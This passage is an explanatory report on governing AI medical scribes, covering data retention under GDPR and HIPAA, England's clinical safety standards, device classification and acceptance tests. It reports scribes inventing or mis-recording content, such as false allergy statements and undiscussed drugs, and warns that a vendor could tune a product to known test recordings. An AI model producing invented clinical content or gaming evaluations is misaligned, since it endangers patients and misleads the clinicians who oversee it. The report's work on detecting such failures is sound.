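According to PPC Land's account of the guidelines, a blockchain designed without erasure in mind may have to be deleted entirely. Deleting a whole chain is practical for a hospital that controls its own log, because it could start a new chain each month and delete the oldest one when its retention period ends. With a three-year period, it would hold about 36 chains at a time and never need to remove an entry from the middle of one.

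The standard for anonymising the remaining data is unsettled. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, would replace a 2014 test and address re-identification by inference. Until they are final, a clinic should treat any remaining hash as personal data and set a date for deleting it.

### Official deletion periods

Official guidance on scribes mostly favours deleting recordings quickly. The Scottish and Manitoban positions below, and Royal Devon's, come from Atiku's comparison.

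| Source | Law | Audio and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England | UK GDPR | May go after sign-off, unless the organisation needs them to monitor safety and accuracy |
| NHS Scotland | UK GDPR | Deleted automatically, unless law or operations require otherwise |
| Royal Devon (patient leaflet) | UK GDPR | Deleted automatically once the documentation is complete |
| Shared Health Manitoba | Canadian law, outside the GDPR | Retention set to 30 days |

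NHS Scotland's wording covers patient data from clinical sessions in general. Manitoba's 30 days is a useful comparison but has no authority in Europe.

If clinics deleted the recording at sign-off, they would have nothing to check the allergy line against once the patient had read the note. NHS England's exception for monitoring gives clinics some room to keep recordings longer, but they would have to change what they tell patients. In NHS England's sample script, the clinician says the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate", which would be false at a clinic that kept audio for 30 days.

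Removing names from old recordings does not reliably exempt them from the storage limit. Atiku quotes the Ontario privacy commissioner's view that voice recordings may be "virtually impossible to de-identify", because software can recognise a speaker from the voice alone. A clinic that wants a long-term test set should use actors or invented consultations.

### An American vendor and a European clinic

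If a German practice uses an American scribe, the GDPR applies because the practice is established in the EU, whatever the patient's nationality. The vendor is normally a processor, a firm that handles data on the instructions of the controller, in this case the practice. Their contract has to cover security, subcontractors, help with patients' requests, and the deletion or return of data when the service ends. If the vendor also uses recordings to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use because it decides the purpose. HIPAA compliance does not establish that a vendor meets these GDPR requirements.

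Transferring the data to the United States also requires a lawful mechanism. One is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which has covered certified American companies since 2023. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but the challenger appealed, so a clinic should check that it is still valid and that the vendor is certified. The main alternative is standard contractual clauses, together with an assessment of whether American law undermines them. These rules apply even to audio stored in Frankfurt if an engineer in Texas can open it, because European regulators treat remote access as a transfer.

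The American habit of keeping de-identified data after a contract ends causes particular trouble under the GDPR. Data that pass HIPAA's Safe Harbor test can still be personal data under the GDPR if anyone could identify the patient by means reasonably likely to be used. For example, a note about an 82-year-old with a rare disease in a small town might pass the Safe Harbor test but still be personal data under the GDPR.

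The second is the litigation hold. A lawsuit in the United States could require the vendor to preserve recordings that the German practice has instructed it to delete after 30 days. An American court order alone doesn't make handing over the data lawful under the GDPR. The vendor should store European recordings separately, with keys that the practice controls, and the contract should require it to report any such order immediately.

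### A retention schedule for one visit

The schedule below applies to the example visit at a US hospital and at a German practice. "Law" marks a period a legal rule sets, and "choice" marks one the organisation chooses and must justify.

| Artefact | HIPAA: US hospital | GDPR: German practice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and full transcript | 90 days (choice) | 30 days (choice) | Gives patients time to read the note and report errors |
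| Draft, edits, and prompt without the transcript | 3 years (choice) | 1 year (choice) | Shows whether the software or the clinician introduced an error |
| Provenance and sign-off records, with the transcript lines behind doses and allergies | As long as the note (choice) | As long as the note (choice) | Lets later readers trace values they still rely on |
| Signed note and amendments | At least 5 years under Medicare, longer in some states (law) | 10 years after treatment ends (law) | Supports later care and is evidence of past care |
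| Basic log entries | 6 years (law on one reading of HIPAA, choice on the other) | 3 years (choice); the first 6 months become law if the scribe is high-risk | Shows who did what, and when |
| Record of consent to recording | 3 years (choice); 6 years for a signed HIPAA authorization (law) | 3 years (choice) | Answers a later claim of secret recording |
| Vendor's copies when the service ends | Returned or destroyed, if feasible (law) | Returned or deleted, as the practice chooses (law) | Stops forgotten copies from outliving the rest |

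The prompt needs special handling because it normally contains the whole transcript. If the practice deleted the transcript after 30 days but kept complete prompts for a year, a copy of the transcript would remain in the prompts. The software should store the vendor's instructions as a shared document and keep references to the chart values, so that the transcript can be deleted on schedule.

Most visits never lead to a legal claim, and a practice can keep drafts longer for the few that might. This weakens the argument for keeping every draft for three years in Germany, where the ordinary deadline for claims is at least that long. A practice would have good evidence for keeping audio longer than 30 days if it found that many patients reported errors in the second month.

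A complaint, an access request or a likely lawsuit should stop the deletion timers for that visit, and the software has to protect the keys as well as the files from deletion. If a patient seen on 1 March disputed the allergy line on 20 March, the German practice would still have the audio, which was due for deletion on 31 March.

If nobody complained and the patient had a stroke on 10 June, the recording would be gone, but the practice would still have the draft, the edits and the transcript lines linked to the dose. If those lines included "no, stay on 5", they would show that the software had kept a dose the clinician had rejected. The practice would have no record that the patient had talked about ibuprofen. The draft left it out and the note never mentioned it, so no transcript line was linked to it, and the patient's words would have been deleted with the audio and the rest of the transcript.

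## The decision to put a system into use

Much of the evidence available after a stroke depends on the scribe, settings and contract the clinic chose before the first visit. Approval for use is the decision to let a particular version of a system draft reports in a particular setting. It needs a named decision-maker, a list of the evidence that person relied on, and conditions for stopping. For the scribe in the example visit, a hospital's medical director might approve version 4.1 for adult outpatient clinics for a year. The hospital would stop using it if a note reached the wrong patient's chart or the vendor changed the model without notice.

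Buying a product from an official list is not the same as approving it for use. England's registry of scribe suppliers had 19 entries in January 2026, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. Official recommendations can also be unreliable. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that scribes recommended by Ontario's government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information in tests. The tests used only two simulated consultations.

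Signing a report doesn't amount to approving the system for use. If a clinician says 2.5 mg, changes it to 5 mg, and the AI scribe records 2.5 mg, the clinician can correct that note before signing it. But the clinician can't tell from one note how often the scribe keeps retracted doses.

### England's requirements, step by step

England has two clinical safety standards for health IT: DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. Together with data protection law and NHS England's guidance, they lead a hospital through roughly these steps:

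1. Appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in clinical risk management. The supplier needs one too.
2. Obtain the supplier's DCB0129 evidence, which includes a hazard log and a safety case. The log lists the ways the product could harm a patient. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires it to follow each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring.
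3. Write the hospital's own hazard log and safety case under DCB0160. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use.
4. Complete a data protection impact assessment, which describes the data, explains why the hospital needs it, and sets out the risks to patients and how to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the UK's data protection regulator before it starts.
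5. Check whether the product is a medical device and whether it works with the hospital's record system.
6. Run any pilot for no more than four months. A pilot doesn't excuse the supplier from any of these requirements.
7. Monitor the scribe with data that the hospital collects and analyses independently of the supplier.

One hazard in the hospital's log could be "scribe records no known drug allergies when nobody asked". The cause might be a template that requires an allergy line, and the possible harm is a penicillin prescription for an allergic patient. Useful controls would be a template that allows "not discussed" and a separate confirmation before signing. Biro's study suggests that clinician review, which many hospitals would also list, is a weak control on its own. Atiku found that safety cases tend not to specify what support clinicians need to catch errors at each visit.

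The safety case and the impact assessment can conflict over how long to keep audio, so whoever approves the system should read both documents together and set the retention period.

A device certificate doesn't replace these steps. Device makers usually manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971, but Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that following it doesn't remove the need for DCB0129.

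The standards are less legally binding than their detail suggests. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies need only "have regard to" the current 2018 versions. Parliament has since created a duty to comply and allowed it to cover IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use those powers for future revisions. NHS England nevertheless tells developers in *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* that compliance is "legally required". In 2025 focus groups, suppliers and care providers said that the standards lacked rules on AI governance and that compliance was not checked enough. A hospital can avoid this legal uncertainty by requiring compliance with DCB0129 in its contract with the supplier.

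### The American guidance

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published joint guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training.

| Question | England | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI |
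|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | A clinical safety officer | A governance structure with relevant expertise |
| What must the supplier provide? | A hazard log and safety case | Information on testing, limits and bias, which the hospital requests |
| What does the hospital produce? | Its own hazard log and safety case | Policies, a risk assessment and a monitoring process |
| Where do incidents go? | Local systems that feed a national NHS service | Voluntary, confidential channels |
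| Is it binding? | A duty to "have regard" | No |

The American guidance is easier to adapt to a small hospital and to different kinds of AI. But a hospital could follow it without writing down what prevents a false allergy statement from reaching a prescriber. An English-style hazard log would record this and take little extra work to keep.

### When drafting software becomes a medical device

UK guidance once appeared to distinguish transcription from summarisation. Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare* describes earlier guidance under which software counted as a medical device if it summarised consultations and the summaries went into the patient's record. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* traces the confusion to an ambiguous February 2025 document on mental health technology.

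The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, moved the line on 29 July 2026. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives examples for Great Britain:

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a visit for a clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the chart for review | No |
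| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Offers "insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by its labels, instructions and marketing. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product if its marketing implies otherwise. An invented diagnosis in a draft does not by itself make a scribe a medical device, but the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against such errors.

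In the example visit, a scribe could remind the clinician that nobody had discussed allergies, because the guidance allows prompts about missing data. If the scribe recommended halving the apixaban dose because of the patient's age and creatinine, it would count as a medical device. It might still fall into Class I, the lowest risk class, because the British rule that the MHRA applies to software reserves Class IIa mainly for diagnosis and monitoring. The EU's rule also covers software that informs treatment decisions.

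The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how they are marketed. It argues that a summary that informs diagnosis or treatment is decision support "in all but name". Doctors and patient advocates also complained that the ruling relies on clinicians to judge products they are not trained to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*.

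The RCP is right that a summary can mislead a clinician whatever its maker intended. But classing scribes as medical devices would not by itself have required independent testing for most of them, because a tool that only summarised would probably have been in Class I, where makers declare their own compliance. Device status would, however, have required makers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Clinics should now put both duties in their contracts.

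This position may change again. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on 6 October. The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation on classification in 2027.

In the United States, software that only documents a visit generally falls outside device regulation. Software that makes recommendations to clinicians can also be exempt under a 2016 law if it meets four conditions:

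- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports a clinician's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- it lets the clinician independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software

A scribe that wrote only "recommended dose: 2.5 mg" would fail the last condition. One that also showed the patient's age, weight, dated creatinine and the labelling rule would have a good case for exemption. Imaging software that proposes findings from a scan can't use the exemption. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

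The American exemption therefore gives vendors a reason to build in provenance for each value. But it depends only on whether a clinician could check the recommendation, not on whether clinicians actually do.

### What Healthwatch England found

The August 2026 press reports of scribe errors draw on *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, which the patient watchdog Healthwatch England published on 16 July 2026. The report combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to respond. Several patients had found errors that their clinician missed. One, a health professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was later told it was a typo.

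The Next Web also reports that one scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one, and that another recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. These accounts show that clinicians miss some errors in ordinary care, but a sample of 44 volunteers can't show how often this happens. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes.

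In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the output. Healthwatch England wants national standards to specify how staff should check summaries and where patients can take complaints.

The Next Web also reports that 27 scribes are in use in England and that none is regulated as a medical device. Healthwatch England's July article does not give the figure of 27, and the claim that none is regulated needs qualifying. A 2026 preprint, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, examined scribes available to UK clinicians and found that nine (7%) claimed Class I status. Six of the nine were on the MHRA's register. The 7% figure implies a market of about 130 products, so the 27 in use may not include any of the six registered ones.

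Neither NHS England nor the MHRA seems to have replied directly to the findings. The two organisations wrote to NHS leaders on the day the new device guidance came out. In their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), they leave users responsible for reviewing the output and ask boards to ensure that staff have training and clear ways to report incidents. They do not specify how to check a summary, although the watchdog had made this one of its main requests. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has since opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals (*Our response to the National Commission recommendations*).

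### Four acceptance tests

A hospital can read a supplier's entire safety case and still not know whether it could trace a dose on a busy day. It would learn more from four practical tests.

In a trace drill, someone picks 30 values from signed reports they didn't write and has five minutes to trace each one to its source. "No known drug allergies" passes if it can be traced to a question and an answer. It fails if nobody asked, because the record should then say so instead of stating that there are no known allergies. Even if all 30 values pass, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. Some of the reports should be older than the audio retention period, to show what can still be traced after the audio is deleted.

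A reconstruction drill starts with an error that the testers planted, and investigators have to find out how it got into the note.

In a downtime test, staff disconnect the scribe during a simulated clinic. They check that clinicians can still write notes, that unfinished recordings aren't lost, and that delayed drafts reach the right charts when the service returns. NHS England's guidance gives 99.9% availability as an example contract target. That allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year, so the service could be offline for a whole clinic day and still meet the target.

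A refusal test uses two actors playing patients. One declines the scribe at the start, and the other withdraws halfway through the visit. Staff then ask the vendor to search for audio, transcripts and drafts. There should be none for the first actor, and only what the second agreed to keep. The clinician also has to finish both notes without cutting either appointment short.

### A reconstruction drill on the example report

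The hospital creates the 82-year-old patient in a test system. An actor plays the patient, the clinician clearly says "stay on 5", and the scribe drafts a note listing apixaban 5 mg. At 14:29 a tester uses a colleague's test account to change the dose to 2.5 mg. The clinician, who knows this is an exercise, signs the note at 14:32, and it goes to a test pharmacy at 14:43.

Two investigators who know none of this then have one working day to find out how 2.5 mg got into the note and who has it now. That day includes any time spent waiting for the vendor.

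1. They retrieve the signed version, which contains 2.5 mg.
2. They ask the vendor for the unedited draft, which contains 5 mg, so the scribe did not introduce the error.
3. The edit history shows the change at 14:29 and the account that made it.
4. The sign-off record shows that 2.5 mg was on the clinician's screen and that the clinician didn't open the transcript.
5. The transmission log shows that the pharmacy needs a correction.

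If the vendor had discarded the draft, the investigators would have a transcript that supports 5 mg and a note that lists 2.5 mg, and would probably blame the scribe. If the vendor took three weeks to answer, the hospital would know that its contractual right to the logs was little use in practice.

A second run should introduce the error somewhere else, such as through an outdated medication list in the test chart. The hospital needs records that let investigators tell whether an error came from the source or from an edit.

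### When to approve the system again

An approval covers the system as the hospital tested it, so some changes should reopen the decision:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Test recordings and a reconstruction drill |
| New function, such as dose suggestions | Device check, hazard log, impact assessment and all four tests |
| New patient group, such as children or patients with interpreters | Hazard log, and test recordings from that group |
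| Shorter retention period | Impact assessment, and a trace drill on older notes |

Wu and colleagues require regression tests for updates to ClinGuard, the supervisory layer for care coordination, to check that existing functions still work. They also require a "shadow" period, in which the new version runs without affecting care. A scribe vendor could offer hospitals the same by producing drafts from the old and new versions side by side before switching.

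The hospital also has to know when the system has changed. The July letter tells NHS organisations to secure contractual rights to audit compliance and manage changes, including when the AI model is updated. The simplest arrangement would be advance notice and a version identifier on every draft, which none of the three scribes in the census supplied.

A hospital can look for unannounced updates by replaying the same recordings through the scribe every week. Suppose one recording never mentions allergies, and the scribe normally writes "no known drug allergies" in 5% of its drafts. If the hospital generates 20 drafts from that recording and 12 contain the line, something has almost certainly changed. Three would be weak evidence, because chance alone would produce three or more in about one week out of 13. Weekly replays catch large changes quickly, but detecting smaller ones takes more drafts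 or several weeks of results. The vendor must not know which recordings are tests, because it could tune the product to them.

### Whether the requirements cost too much time

All of this takes time, and overworked clinicians want help now. The best British evidence for this objection is an NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters, which Hassey and Gooch (2026) report in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients and saved two to three minutes per consultation, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. Hassey and Gooch don't dispute the figures but argue that writing the note is part of how a doctor thinks about a patient.

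Clinicians report benefits beyond speed. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used scribes. Of these 141, 80% reported spending less time on documentation, 70% reported a lower cognitive load, and 55% thought the notes were better than their usual ones. Concordance's *NHS digital scribes* cites an American study which found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell by 21.2 percentage points.

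A clinician who saved two to three minutes on each of 20 visits would gain 40 to 60 minutes a day. At a hospital with 50 clinicians, a month's delay would forgo roughly 670 to 1,000 hours of savings. That is more than the 450 or so hours that three people would spend working full-time on the approval that month.

The savings may be smaller in practice. Kashiouris and colleagues found little difference in editing time, and 32% of the GPs who used scribes saw errors often or always. Those GPs had also chosen to use a scribe, so they may be more enthusiastic than colleagues who would be required to use one.

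A stronger reason for speed is that clinicians may not wait for approval. Another 39% of the GPs surveyed intended to adopt a scribe soon, and NHS England warns that some staff use products without their organisation's approval. If a doctor uses an unapproved app on a personal phone, the practice may have no draft, log or consent record. A slow approval process could therefore make notes harder to trace.

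Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical safety officer at the scribe vendor Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. Heidi has an interest in this view because 86% of the scribe users in the GP survey used its product. Training is quick and worth doing, but it can't recover a draft the vendor has deleted.

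The objection justifies shortening the process but not skipping it. A hospital could start with ten clinicians and a scribe that only documents visits. It should finish the safety case, the impact assessment, and the refusal and downtime tests before using the scribe with real patients, then run the trace and reconstruction drills within two weeks. If the drills fail, ten clinicians, rather than 50, have to go back to typing.

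A practice with three doctors can't do all this alone. Its regional NHS body could run the reconstruction drill and the weekly replays once for each product and share the results. The practice would then only need to test refusals, downtime and a few traces in its own record system.
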